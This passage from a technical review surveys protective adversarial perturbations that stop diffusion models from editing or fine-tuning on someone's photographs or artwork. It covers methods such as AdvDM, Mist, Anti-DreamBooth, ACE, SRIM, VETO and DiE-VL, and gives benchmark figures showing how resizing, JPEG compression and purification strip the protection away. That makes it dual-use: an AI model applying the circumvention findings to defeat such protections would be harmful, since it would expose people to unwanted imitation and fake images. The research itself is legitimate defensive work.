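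More updates strengthened the attack, raising the FID from 123 after 10 updates to 186 after 40 and 212 after 1,000, but the time per picture also grew from 2 seconds to 6 and then to 167. Limiting the perturbation to 2/255 left the attack with almost no effect, as the FID was 54.5, compared with 54.0 for untouched photographs.

### The loss in one dimension

A picture with a single pixel shows what raising this loss does. Let the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and take the noise level at which α² = σ² = 0.5. The noisy value x_t = αx + σε then also has variance 1, and the best possible estimate of the noise is σx_t. For one particular picture x, the error is

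ε − σ(αx + σε) = 0.5ε − 0.5x.

Squaring this and averaging over ε gives an expected error of

0.25 + 0.25x².

The error is 0.25 at the centre of the data, 0.5 at x = 1 and 1.25 at x = 2. Its gradient is 0.5x, so an attacker who follows it to increase the error moves x away from the centre, towards less probable values.

A single noise draw gives the gradient 0.5x − 0.5ε, which has the wrong sign whenever ε is larger than x. This happens in 16% of draws at x = 1 and in 46% at x = 0.1. This is one reason AdvDM benefits from hundreds of updates, even though eight steps of 1/255 are enough to reach the perturbation limit.

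The example supports the idea that a higher loss goes with a lower probability, but it does not show how much damage to expect. A limit of 8/255 allows a change of about 0.06 on the model's scale. Moving x from 1 to 1.06 raises the expected error from 0.50 to 0.53 and lowers the density by only 6%. In a real photograph, thousands of such changes can add up, the encoder can amplify them, and the network's predictions can be wrong on inputs unlike its training data. The example leaves out this last effect because it uses an ideal denoiser, whose error grows only because unusual values make the noise harder to predict.

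An improbable picture doesn't have to look bad, either. In *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023) call this a mismatch of objectives, because the owner wants the imitator to get ugly pictures, which can be quite probable, while the attack makes the original unlike a real image. The example also keeps the denoiser fixed, which is reasonable for editing and textual inversion, but fine-tuning changes the network whose error the owner raised.

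### The choice of noise level

AdvDM draws its noise levels at random, but they aren't equally useful. If the data have standard deviation s in some direction, the part of the expected error that depends on x is

α²σ²x² / (α²s² + σ²)².

The table shows the gradient of the expected error along the two directions from the earlier Gaussian example, lighting (s = 1) and a fine checkerboard (s = 0.1). The picture is one standard deviation from the centre in each direction.

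| Noise level | Lighting (s = 1) | Checkerboard (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low, α² = 0.99 | 0.02 | 5.0 |
| Medium, α² = 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| High, α² = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The gradient consists almost entirely of fine patterns at low noise and mostly of broad ones at medium and high noise. A protective perturbation may change each pixel by only a few brightness levels, which is very little compared with how much lighting varies between photographs but a lot compared with how much the checkerboard varies. The owner therefore gains most from low noise levels. Signed steps make a poor choice of noise level more harmful, because each step is the same size however small the gradient is.

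*SimAC* (2023), a method for protecting photographs of faces, gives a similar reason for avoiding high noise levels: they hide fine detail, so they are unsuitable for adding a fine adversarial pattern. Its search samples five time steps and computes the total size of the gradient at each. It discards the steps within 20 of the one with the smallest gradient and perturbs the picture using the one with the largest. It repeats this until at most 100 time steps remain or it runs out of updates, and then uses only the remaining interval. According to *SimAC*, choosing time steps at random makes the protection slower and weaker for the same limit on the perturbation.

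A large gradient isn't always useful, though. A survey, *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (2024), mentions an observation that the attacked model's smoothness varies between time steps. Where the model is less smooth, the gradient is accurate over a shorter distance, so a full update to the image may raise the error less than the gradient's size suggests. Low noise levels also favour fine patterns, which are the easiest for purification to remove.

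### Dropping the network's Jacobian

For one draw, the gradient of the loss with respect to the clean latent is

2α_t (∂ε_θ/∂z_t)ᵀ (ε_θ − ε).

The Jacobian in the middle requires a backward pass through the denoising network, which accounts for much of the time and memory. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, leave it out. They use a multiple of α_t(ε_θ − ε) as the gradient at the latent and backpropagate only through the encoder. They argue that the encoder is the vulnerable part, so an exact gradient through the denoiser is unnecessary. For 100 updates on a 512 × 512 image, this cut the time from about 65 seconds to 30 and the memory from 16 GB to 8 GB.

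This approximation has a simple meaning. Since ε averages to zero, the average of α_t(ε_θ − ε) is

α_t E[ε_θ(z_t, t, c)] ≈ −α_t σ_t E[∇ log p_t(z_t)].

Increasing the loss this way moves the latent in the direction opposite to the score, averaged over noisy copies of the latent. The idea comes from score distillation, which follows the score instead to make three-dimensional objects with an image model.

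Omitting the Jacobian from the gradient seems to weaken the attack only a little. At the weakest of three editing strengths, the FID of the edited images was 62 when the inputs were untouched, 252 when they were perturbed with AdvDM, and 243 when they were perturbed with the approximate gradient. Xue and colleagues also show that the loss rises in nearly the same way with and without the Jacobian.

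### Descending the loss

Xue and colleagues then changed the picture to lower the noise-prediction error instead. The edits came out blurred, although one would expect a lower error to help the person editing. The one-dimensional example would lead us to expect something similar, since descending the loss moves x towards 0, the average of the data, and an average of many photographs is a blur. Xue and colleagues give much the same explanation. This explanation fits high noise levels better than low ones, where the nearest peak of the density may be a single sharp picture.

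Descent protects images against editing better by human rankings than by FID. With the approximate gradient, descent gave an FID of 206, compared with 243 for ascent and 342 for an encoder attack, where a higher FID indicates stronger protection. But when 53 people ranked the methods, with 5 points for the strongest protection and 1 for the weakest, descent averaged 4.3, the encoder attack 3.2 and AdvDM 2.0. They also found descent's perturbation the most natural. The survey left out ascent with the approximate gradient, so its comparison of descent with ascent relies on the original AdvDM. The two measures may differ because a blurred picture can be useless to an editor and still have a lower FID than one full of coloured patterns.

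The result doesn't carry over to training. Xue and colleagues rate descent as their weakest option against textual inversion, giving it one star out of three and ascent three. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) tested descent against LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added modules instead of all the weights. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, with four pictures for each of 20 people and 20 artists and a perturbation limit of 12/255. For faces, they multiplied the share of generated pictures with a detectable face by those faces' similarity to the real person, so a lower score means better protection. Photographs protected by descent scored 0.498, worse than the 0.443 for unprotected ones. For artworks, however, descent lowered the similarity to the artist's style from 0.379 to 0.293, while AdvDM lowered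 it only to 0.359.

The result on faces probably occurs because lowering the loss makes a photograph more typical for the model, and therefore easier to learn. The reason artworks behave differently is less clear, but blurring may remove brushwork that matters for a style while leaving the features that identify a face.

### Mist's combined loss

Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combine the noise-prediction error with an encoder attack. If y is a target image, Mist searches for the δ that solves

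maximise w E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² − ‖𝓔(x + δ) − 𝓔(y)‖.

The weight w balances the two terms. Liang and Wu wanted a perturbation that works against several uses at once, because an artist doesn't know what an imitator will do. They perturbed Van Gogh's paintings within a limit of 17/255, about twice AdvDM's, and compared textual inversion with DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the denoising network on a few pictures. The DreamBooth test used Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, and fine-tuned the text encoder too. Higher FIDs mean better protection.

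| Loss | FID, textual inversion | FID, DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 238 | 274 |
| Encoder term only | 419 | 393 |
| Combined, w = 1,000 | 454 | 429 |
| Combined, w = 10,000 | 371 | 445 |
| Combined, w = 100,000 | 416 | 357 |
| Noise-prediction error only | 466 | 376 |

Raising the noise-prediction error worked best against textual inversion, which keeps the same weights the owner used to compute the perturbation. DreamBooth changes the denoiser's weights, and the encoder term worked better against it. Liang and Wu point out that DreamBooth doesn't change the image encoder, so damage to the latent lasts through training.

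The combined loss was the best choice against DreamBooth, but changing the weight had no consistent effect. The default weight, 10,000, gave the best result in one column and the worst of the five attacks in the other. Each trained model generated only 50 pictures, too few for a reliable FID, so chance could explain much of this variation. The target image mattered at least as much as the weight. With the encoder term alone, the FID under DreamBooth was 326 for a plain black target and 498 for a high-contrast photograph of a building.

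### Anti-DreamBooth's moving target

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, deal with the changing weights directly. The imitator starts from a public model and trains it on the published photographs x_i + δ_i, using a prompt with a rare word such as "a photo of sks person". The owner wants the resulting model to be bad at the clean photographs:

maximise 𝓛(θ*, x_i) over δ_i, where θ* minimises Σ_i 𝓛_DB(θ, x_i + δ_i).

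Here 𝓛 is the noise-prediction loss, and 𝓛_DB adds a term that keeps the model able to draw other people. Every trial value of δ would need a complete training run, so Le and colleagues approximate the problem by repeating three steps with a stand-in for the imitator's model:

1. Copy the stand-in and fine-tune the copy on some clean photographs of the person.
2. Freeze the copy and use PGD to raise its noise-prediction error on the photographs that need protection.
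3. Fine-tune the stand-in itself on the newly perturbed photographs.

The next round starts from the updated stand-in, so the perturbation adapts to a model that has already trained on earlier versions of the perturbation. A simpler variant fine-tunes one copy of the model on clean photographs and then keeps it fixed.

They tested both on Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, using 50 people from each of two face datasets and four protected photographs per person. They measured identity similarity only on pictures in which a detector found a face.

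| Protection | VGGFace2: no face found | VGGFace2: identity similarity | CelebA-HQ: no face found | CelebA-HQ: identity similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 0.63 | 10% | 0.68 |
| Fixed copy | 56% | 0.33 | 34% | 0.48 |
| Alternating | 63% | 0.33 | 31% | 0.50 |

Both methods protect well, but there is little evidence that alternating is better. Le and colleagues consider it better because it imitates DreamBooth more closely. On CelebA-HQ, however, it did slightly worse than the fixed copy on both measures and took five minutes instead of two.

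Forty participants looked at six generated pictures per person. Protection lowered the average number they judged to be of good quality from 4.7 to 0.4, and the number they judged to show the right person from 3.7 to 1.2. Protection is much less effective if the imitator also has a few unprotected photographs, which is a problem for anyone who already has photographs online. When two of the imitator's four photographs were unprotected, the detector found no face in 29% of pictures and identity similarity was 0.53. With three unprotected, the result was almost the same as with no protection.

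Le and colleagues also tried to pull every photograph towards one target image, because they thought unrelated perturbations might cancel out during training. Their reasoning turned out to be good, but their version failed. On VGGFace2, no face was found in only 7% of pictures, the same as without protection.

### Why disrupting an edit may not disrupt fine-tuning

An editing model encodes the photograph once, and its weights never change. If the latent is wrong, nothing later in the process is there to correct it. Xue and colleagues found that edits of protected pictures closely resembled what the encoder and decoder alone made of them, with the same blurs and coloured patterns. (The wrong latent can still leave the prompt in charge. Tang and colleagues suggest that perturbations give the model more flexibility during editing, which strengthens its adherence to the prompt.)

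Fine-tuning lowers the same loss that the owner has raised. An imitator who trained long enough could teach the model to predict the noise added to the protected pictures quite well. The protection then depends on what the model learns during fine-tuning, which a large initial error doesn't determine.

Zheng and colleagues tested the same perturbations against both uses on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using photographs of faces and a perturbation limit of 4/255. Lower similarity between the edit and the photograph means the protection changed the edit more. ACE is their own attack, and ACE+ adds an encoder term to it.

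| Protection | Similarity of edit to photograph | No face found after LoRA | Identity similarity after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 2% | 0.69 |
| AdvDM | 83.4 | 4% | 0.71 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 84.1 | 33% | 0.48 |
| ACE | 74.7 | 100% | no faces to compare |
| ACE+ | 67.5 | 7% | 0.58 |

AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth disrupted edits about equally, but AdvDM did nothing to stop LoRA from learning the face. The contrast is sharper in the last two rows, where adding the encoder term made ACE better at disrupting edits but much worse at making faces undetectable after fine-tuning.

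ACE lowers ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − 𝓣‖², where 𝓣 is the latent of a busy, high-contrast pattern, so the errors on all protected pictures share a pattern. Zheng and colleagues propose that fine-tuning teaches the model to cancel this shared error. When the model later generates a picture, it applies the same correction with no error to cancel, and the reversed pattern appears. If each photograph produces a different error, as with AdvDM, no single correction helps with all of them. As evidence, they report a cosine of −0.30 between the original model's error on protected pictures and the fine-tuned model's error on clean ones. The negative sign fits their explanation, but the relationship is loose. In a survey of 1,304 artists, ACE spoiled the output more than Anti-DreamBooth in 55% of examples, a much smaller advantage than it has when measured with the face detector.

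Park and colleagues tested the idea more directly, by separating the size of the error from its direction. Let r = ε_θ − ε be the error on a protected picture and r_target the average error on a chosen target image. Their loss rewards only growth along the target's direction:

maximise ⟨r, r_target⟩ / ‖r_target‖.

They optimised this and several alternatives in the same PGD loop, again with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a limit of 12/255, then fine-tuned with LoRA on photographs of ten people. The face score is the one described above.

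| What the perturbation does | Size of the error before fine-tuning | Face score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5 | 0.406 |
| Raises the error in any direction (AdvDM's loss) | 57.4 | 0.346 |
| Moves the prediction towards a target latent (ACE's loss) | 48.5 | 0.255 |
| Makes r equal to r_target | 33.2 | 0.360 |
| Raises the error along r_target | 52.1 | 0.069 |

AdvDM's loss produced the largest error but almost the weakest protection, so the size of the error poorly predicts what fine-tuning will learn. A shared direction isn't sufficient either, since the face score was still 0.247 when Park and colleagues raised the error along ACE's direction. Why r_target works so much better remains unexplained. Making r equal to r_target gives the error the right direction but also shrinks it, and at limits up to 8/255 this left faces easier to copy than unprotected ones, which is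 consistent with the result for descent.

They also trained a small diffusion model to produce such perturbations without a new search for each picture. In their full comparison, it took about one second per picture and reached a face score of 0.061. AdvDM took 11 seconds and reached 0.345, and Anti-DreamBooth took 92 seconds and reached 0.311. The test conditions favoured protection, because the imitator fine-tuned the same public model used to build it.

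The rankings differ between studies. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, PhotoGuard's encoder attack didn't reduce identity similarity after LoRA fine-tuning (0.72, compared with 0.69 without protection). Park and colleagues found that the same attack lowered the face score from 0.443 to 0.151, far more than Anti-DreamBooth did. Park and colleagues used a perturbation limit three times as large and trained on 4 pictures per person instead of 20. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

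### The loss in flow-matching models

Newer models predict a velocity instead of noise, but they still train on a squared error. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, set out the losses for noise prediction, flow matching and rectified flow together. (In their flow formulas, time runs from noise at 0 to data at 1, the reverse of the convention used here.) With z_t = (1 − t) z_0 + t ε and z_0 = 𝓔(x + δ), the counterpart of AdvDM is

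maximise E ‖v_θ(z_t, t, c) − (ε − z_0)‖².

The earlier conversion from velocity to noise prediction gives

ε_θ − ε = (1 − t) [v_θ − (ε − z_0)].

The velocity loss is therefore the noise-prediction loss divided by (1 − t)². In the one-dimensional example, t = 0.5 gives the same proportions of data and noise as before, and the expected velocity error is 1 + x², four times 0.25 + 0.25x². Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of a gradient, so an attack that draws one t per update takes the same steps with either loss. If it averages over several draws of t before each step, the velocity loss gives more weight to high noise levels, which are less useful for a faint perturbation.

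The correct velocity, ε − z_0, depends on the perturbed image, unlike the correct noise, ε. Code that treats the velocity target as a constant therefore computes the wrong gradient. In the one-dimensional example at t = 0.25, the gradient becomes −0.48x instead of 0.32x, so the attack moves the image towards the centre of the data instead of away from it.

Some recent editors, such as FLUX.1 Kontext, start from a separate noisy latent and read the photograph as extra context alongside the text. *DeContext as Defense* (2025) describes a baseline attack on such models called Diff-PGD. Diff-PGD draws a time step and a prompt at random, then perturbs the context photograph to raise the velocity error on the picture being generated. The argument about improbable pictures no longer applies directly, because the noisy latent doesn't contain the perturbation. The error rises only if the altered context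 shifts the network's prediction away from the picture it should produce.

*Copying As Defense* (2026) runs this baseline on the editors FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit, with a pool of 60 editing instructions and steps of 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1. The models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, but the attack stores the perturbed photograph in 32 bits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so storing the photograph that way would round off a large part of every step.

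## Whether image perturbations survive processing and newer models

A photograph's owner computes a protective perturbation for one exact file, using a particular model's weights. Someone editing the photograph may start from a smaller or compressed copy, may clean it first, and may use a model released after the owner posted the photograph. Each of these changes weakens the perturbation in a different way.

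### What resizing removes

Photographs often have 10 megapixels or more, but editors shrink their input to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* that the photographs' owners don't know by how much. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels. PGD tends to produce noise-like perturbations that push neighbouring pixels in different directions, so most of the change cancels in the average. If each side of the picture shrinks by a factor s, each new pixel averages s² old ones, and independent changes typically become s times smaller. At s = 4, a change of 4 brightness levels typically falls to about 1.

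Guo and colleagues measured the LPIPS distance between edits of a protected photograph and edits of the unprotected original, where a higher value means more disruption. For perturbations computed at full size on 2-megapixel photographs, the distance fell from 0.157 without resizing to 0.077 at s = 2 and 0.044 at s = 3.

An owner can instead compute the perturbation on a small copy and enlarge it. The coarser pattern survives more shrinking but still works best over a limited range of sizes. When the researchers computed Mist's encoder attack at one megapixel and enlarged it for photographs of about 11 megapixels, the distance fell from 0.222 at s = 2 to 0.097 at s = 8.

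### What compression and purification remove

JPEG compression splits a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds to a whole number. If the step is 20 and the strength is 43, JPEG stores 2, which decodes to 40. A perturbation that raises the strength to 47 also gives 2, so it disappears. One that raises it to 51 gives 3, which decodes to 60, so some changes survive and even grow. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, where many perturbations have much of their strength.

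Purification with a diffusion model removes more of the perturbation, because the model has learned what photographs look like and replaces fine detail with its own. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compared JPEG with EditorClean, their purifier, which is built on a different model from the one the protections targeted. They tested six protections on 2,100 editing tasks, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table gives the PSNR between each edit and Stable Diffusion 1.5's edit of the untouched photograph, so higher values mean weaker protection.

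| Protection | No cleaning | JPEG | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 14.66 | 16.39 | 17.52 |
| Mist | 14.57 | 16.32 | 17.87 |
| AdvDM | 15.70 | 16.27 | 18.53 |
| Score distillation | 16.03 | 16.98 | 19.14 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 18.35 | 19.32 |
| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 16.94 | 19.35 |
| None | (identical) | 22.23 | 19.58 |

The last row is the control, an unprotected photograph. EditorClean changes the edit even in this case, so 19.58 is roughly the best score it could reach. Results for three protections are within half a decibel of that, so almost none of their effect remains. PhotoGuard and Mist keep some effect at this limit. At 8/255, all six came within about 0.2 decibels of the control.

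Protection against style imitation was even more fragile. Zhao and colleagues ran textual inversion on works by three artists, with perturbations limited to 8/255. A classifier recognised the style in 99.7% of pictures generated from unprotected works and 12.3% of those generated from works protected with PhotoGuard. JPEG compression alone raised the PhotoGuard rate to 92.3%, and EditorClean raised it to 97.7%.

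### What a different editor changes

A gradient shows which small change most disturbs one particular network. The same change may disturb a network with different weights little more than random noise would. How well a perturbation transfers to a new editor depends on how much the editor's model has in common with the one used to compute the perturbation.

Perturbations that Zhao and colleagues computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 disrupted the related version 2.0 about as much as 1.5 itself. But when they gave images perturbed this way to five other editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, all five made the requested edits, even though the perturbations had not been removed first. They showed this result with example pictures, not scores. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) also reports that perturbations made on Stable Diffusion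 1.5 tend to work less well on transformer-based models.

Recomputing an old attack on the new editor avoids the transfer problem, but the attack may still target the wrong part of the editor. *Copying As Defense* tests this on FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit, using 20 portraits and 30 synthetic full-body pictures, with 15 edits of each and a perturbation limit of 12/255. A vision-language model counted an edit as successful only if it made the requested change, kept the person's identity and had no major visual faults. The last row of the table shows the paper's own method, Copying-as-Defense.

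| Protection | FLUX, portraits | FLUX, full body | FIBO, portraits | FIBO, full body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| PhotoGuard's encoder attack | 78.0% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| Diff-PGD (raises the velocity error) | 52.0% | 44.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% |
| DeContext (lowers attention to the photograph) | 21.0% | 24.9% | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| Copying-as-Defense | 16.0% | 5.1% | 18.3% | 56.4% |

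PhotoGuard hardly prevented any edits, even with access to each editor's own encoder. But encoder attacks still work on some transformers. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) tested the same attack at the same limit on the newer FLUX.2. People judged 89.3% of edits within the original scene successful without protection and only 11.3% with it. On FIBO Edit, 59.3% were still successful at a limit of 32/255, compared with 86.0% without protection. The encoder's vulnerability seems to vary a lot between editors, and newer ones aren't always harder to attack.

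### Preparing for unknown sizes and compression

The usual way to handle unknown processing is expectation over transformation, applied here to random resizing and compression instead of random noise. The resulting perturbation works well on average but can still fail under extreme resizing or compression.

Guo and colleagues try to protect the worst case with a method called SRIM. It maximises the relative change in the latent,

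D_s = ‖𝓔(R_s(x + δ)) − 𝓔(R_s(x))‖ / ‖𝓔(R_s(x))‖,

where R_s shrinks each side by a factor s. The search spreads a handful of sizes across the likely range and processes one of them per update, preferring those where D_s has been smallest. The researchers tested 160 photographs on the smallest FLUX.2 editor, with a limit of 4/255 and two instructions, one for a watercolour and one for snowy weather. The table gives the LPIPS distance between edits.

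| Protection | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mist, computed at one megapixel | 0.222 | 0.168 | 0.097 |
| Mist, averaged over random sizes | 0.323 | 0.307 | 0.192 |
| SRIM's loss, averaged over random sizes | 0.473 | 0.518 | 0.382 |
| SRIM | 0.463 | 0.514 | 0.466 |

Most of SRIM's advantage over Mist comes from its loss, since changing only the loss doubles the result at s = 8. The choice of sizes adds a smaller gain, which comes from using the largest and smallest sizes often enough. In a test on 40 photographs, choosing among SRIM's sizes almost evenly gave a worst-case distance of 0.406, while favoring the weakest gave 0.398.

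SRIM's perturbation is also more visible than Mist's at the same limit. At matched visibility, SRIM still had about twice the effect, 0.341 compared with 0.159 for the best older method.

SRIM wasn't optimised to survive compression, and compression removes much of its effect. JPEG at quality 75 lowered the worst-case distance from 0.398 to 0.150, and adding faint noise before compression lowered it to 0.077. The same protected photographs worked on three FLUX.2 editors, but those editors share an encoder. Guo and colleagues computed new perturbations for InstructPix2Pix, an older editor, using its own encoder, so they didn't test transfer between encoders.

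*DCT-Shield* prepares for compression by changing the whole numbers that JPEG stores. If q holds these numbers and D is decompression, it searches for the δ that solves

minimise ‖𝓔(D(q + δ))‖, with every entry of δ between −1 and 1.

Adding δ after the rounding keeps the gradient usable, because the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. A change of one full unit should survive later compression at the same or higher quality, because the rounding steps are no larger. On 150 pictures edited with InstructPix2Pix, DCT-Shield disrupted edits about as much as PhotoGuard (LPIPS 0.684 versus 0.679) with less visible noise. It kept more of its effect than the older protections at JPEG qualities from 65 to 95, and did better on most measures after cropping and resizing.

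Those experiments used InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 1.5, not a transformer editor. They also tested compression and resizing separately, although a website often does both. When resizing comes first, it moves the perturbation onto different 8 × 8 blocks, so a change of one stored unit does not stay one unit.

### Aiming at the purifier

Yang and colleagues' method, AntiPure, attacks the purifier. It raises the purifier's noise-prediction error, strengthens fine patterns in its estimate of the clean image, and makes its predictions at different noise levels more alike. The purifier should then leave faults in the picture that a model fine-tuned on it will learn.

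Yang and colleagues purified protected faces with GrIDPure, which runs many short rounds of noising and denoising, and then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them with DreamBooth. On CelebA-HQ, the generated faces had an identity similarity of 0.611 with AntiPure and 0.642 with Anti-DreamBooth, the best of the older methods, compared with 0.694 for photographs that were neither protected nor purified. The person therefore remains recognisable. Yang and colleagues say that severe distortion after purification isn't realistic, and they aim instead for visible faults that help people spot a fake.

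The comparison doesn't include unprotected photographs run through the same purifier, so some of the drop from 0.694 may come from purification alone. More rounds of purification did make AntiPure stronger. Similarity fell from 0.636 after 10 iterations to 0.599 after 40, while Anti-DreamBooth mostly got weaker. But AntiPure needs the purifier's weights, and the experiments cover fine-tuning with DreamBooth and LoRA, not instruction-based editing.

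### Changing what a transformer editor attends to

A transformer editor divides the photograph, the instruction and the unfinished picture into small units called tokens. At each layer, every token of the unfinished picture combines information from all three groups using attention weights that add up to 1. DeContext lowers the weights on the photograph's tokens so that the editor fails to preserve the person's likeness.

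However, attention weight taken away from the photograph moves elsewhere, and much of it can go to the instruction. *Copying As Defense* demonstrates this by changing the attention weights inside FLUX.1 Kontext directly. With direct attention to the photograph blocked, the editor still produced plausible pictures that followed the instruction. With all attention in the early layers forced onto the photograph, it increasingly reproduced the photograph instead of editing it. When the input was plain black, blocking attention to it still gave a new picture, while forcing attention onto it gave a black one.

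DeContext also averages over the whole picture. In one full-body example, the face covered only 49 of 1,024 tokens, so changes to the background could greatly lower the average.

*Copying As Defense* therefore increases the model's attention to the photograph. The perturbation minimises the average of (1 − m)² over the new picture's tokens in the early layers, where m is a token's total attention weight on the photograph. The computation can stop after those layers, so protecting a photograph for FLUX.1 Kontext took 10.8 minutes, compared with 16.4 for DeContext.

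In these layers, raising attention blocks edits far better than lowering it. With everything else equal, raising attention left 5.1% of full-body edits successful, compared with 80.7% for lowering it. DeContext lowers attention in later layers and left 24.9% of edits successful on the same pictures, so lowering attention can also help in the right layers.

Some of the results described as "copying" were not faithful copies. On FLUX.1 Kontext, the edit failed but the face often changed too, and identity similarity to the original was only 0.33 for portraits and 0.27 for full-body pictures. The experiments gave the method white-box access to both editors and didn't include compression, resizing or purification.

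Grebe and colleagues also let attention to the photograph rise, but they try to make it unselective. Their method, VETO, maximises the entropy of the attention weights between the photograph and the new picture, in both directions. If a token gives total weight m to the photograph, spread in proportions q_j, its contribution is

−Σ_j m q_j log(m q_j) = m H(q) − m log m,

where H(q) is the entropy of the proportions. A weight of 0.4 on a single token contributes 0.37. The same weight spread evenly over 1,000 tokens contributes 3.13. The editor still receives information from the photograph but can't easily pick out the part it needs.

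With VETO's perturbations limited to 4/255 on FLUX.2, people judged 0.7% of edits within the original scene successful, down from 89.3%. When the instruction moved the person into a new scene, success fell from 88.7% to 7.3%. DeContext left 50.7% of those edits successful at its chosen limit of 32/255. VETO needed larger perturbations on FIBO Edit, where a limit of 12/255 reduced success within the original scene from 86.0% to 12.7%.

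The main results use perturbations computed separately for each editor. Grebe and colleagues report that images protected against one editor are also protected against its fine-tuned and distilled versions (distilled versions learn to imitate the original, usually in fewer steps). This is useful because people often run such versions, but protecting images against an unrelated editor without recomputing the perturbation is much harder.

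### Misleading the model that interprets the instruction

Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit first pass the photograph and the instruction to a vision-language model, whose output specifies what the diffusion network should change. A separate encoder supplies the photograph's appearance. *NullEdit* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation to try to make the editor return the photograph nearly unchanged.

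Let h(x, p) be the vision-language model's output for photograph x and instruction p, and p_0 an instruction to change nothing. NullEdit minimises

Sim(h(x + δ, p), h(x, p)) − λ Sim(h(x + δ, p), h(x, p_0)),

where Sim is the average cosine similarity and λ is close to 1. The first term moves the output away from the normal edit, and the second pulls it towards no edit. Using the first alone gave badly corrupted pictures. The second alone left most edits intact, because the two reference outputs describe the same photograph and are already similar.

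On Step1X-Edit with CelebA-HQ faces, a learned score for following instructions fell from 0.59 to −1.22, while identity similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.55. The rise in similarity makes sense because a successful edit changes the face more than no edit does. Qwen-Image-Edit's outputs preserved the photograph less well than Step1X-Edit's, with a structural similarity of 0.58 compared with 0.78.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) then tested in *DiE-VL* whether one protected file works on both editors and survives processing. Their method, also called DiE-VL, moves the vision-language model's output away from normal at several layers, without steering it towards "no edit". It optimises over 60 combinations of system prompt and instruction, as well as resizing and JPEG quality down to 80. A language model scored from 0 to 10 how well each edit followed instructions that the optimisation hadn't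 used. The table covers 50 editing tasks.

| | Step1X: no processing | Step1X: JPEG 80 | Step1X: 0.7× size | Qwen: no processing | Qwen: JPEG 80 | Qwen: 0.7× size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9.38 | 9.26 | 8.98 | 9.38 | 9.38 | 9.18 |
| NullEdit | 5.08 | 8.40 | 5.90 | 8.58 | 8.50 | 8.46 |
| DiE-VL | 1.30 | 2.10 | 2.18 | 2.00 | 6.52 | 2.28 |

Compression removed most of NullEdit's protection on the first editor, and the protection barely transferred to the second. DiE-VL did much better, though JPEG compression at quality 80 restored a good part of Qwen-Image-Edit's editing ability.

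Both editors contain Qwen2.5-VL, the vision-language model that DiE-VL attacks. The result shows that a perturbation can survive different prompts, image sizes and diffusion networks when the vision-language model stays the same. An editor with a different vision-language model would be a harder test. The resizing was also mild, at 0.7 and 1.2 times the original size, while Guo and colleagues shrank each side by up to a factor of eight. The reported processing tests don't include purification.

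### What counts as a failed edit

These papers measure protection in different, sometimes opposite, ways. *Copying As Defense* counts low identity similarity as good protection, while *NullEdit* counts high similarity as good. If an editor returned the photograph unchanged, the protection would score badly by the first measure and perfectly by the second.

As in the earlier witch example, an edit can differ greatly from the clean one and still follow the prompt. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao and colleagues computed AdvDM perturbations directly on Step1X-Edit and called the protection effective. The edits had an LPIPS distance of 0.42 from the clean ones, but their similarity to the prompt was 20.6, no worse than the 20.4 without protection. In *DiE-VL*, AdvDM lowered the instruction score on the same editor only from 8.85 to 8.15. The two papers used different photographs and settings,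 but their results suggest that AdvDM changes the picture without stopping the edit.

SRIM's results need a check of this kind because they show that edits of protected photographs look different but don't measure how often the editor failed to produce a watercolour or a snowy scene.

Model judges that check whether an edit followed the instruction are better suited to the question, but they can exaggerate protection. When EditShield, an encoder attack, was tested on FIBO Edit, the judge in *VETO* rated 10.7% of edits within the original scene as successful, while people rated 38.0% as successful. Both *VETO* and *Copying As Defense* also count an edit as failed if the person's identity is lost. That criterion suits someone who fears a convincing fake of themselves, but not someone who wants to prevent violent or sexual pictures altogether, because the editor may still produce one with a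 different face.

### The owner has to choose first

Once other people have downloaded a protected image, its owner can't change their copies, but editors and cleaning methods can still change. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective perturbations, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason that a perturbation's survival through ordinary processing reveals little about whether it will withstand an informed opponent. They find that claims of protection most often fail against people who deliberately work around it.

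The person editing can also see whether an attempt worked and try again. If a protection has an independent 80% chance of holding against each of five combinations of cleaning method and editor, it has about a 33% chance of holding against all five. Someone who fails with all five can keep the file and try the next editor that comes out.

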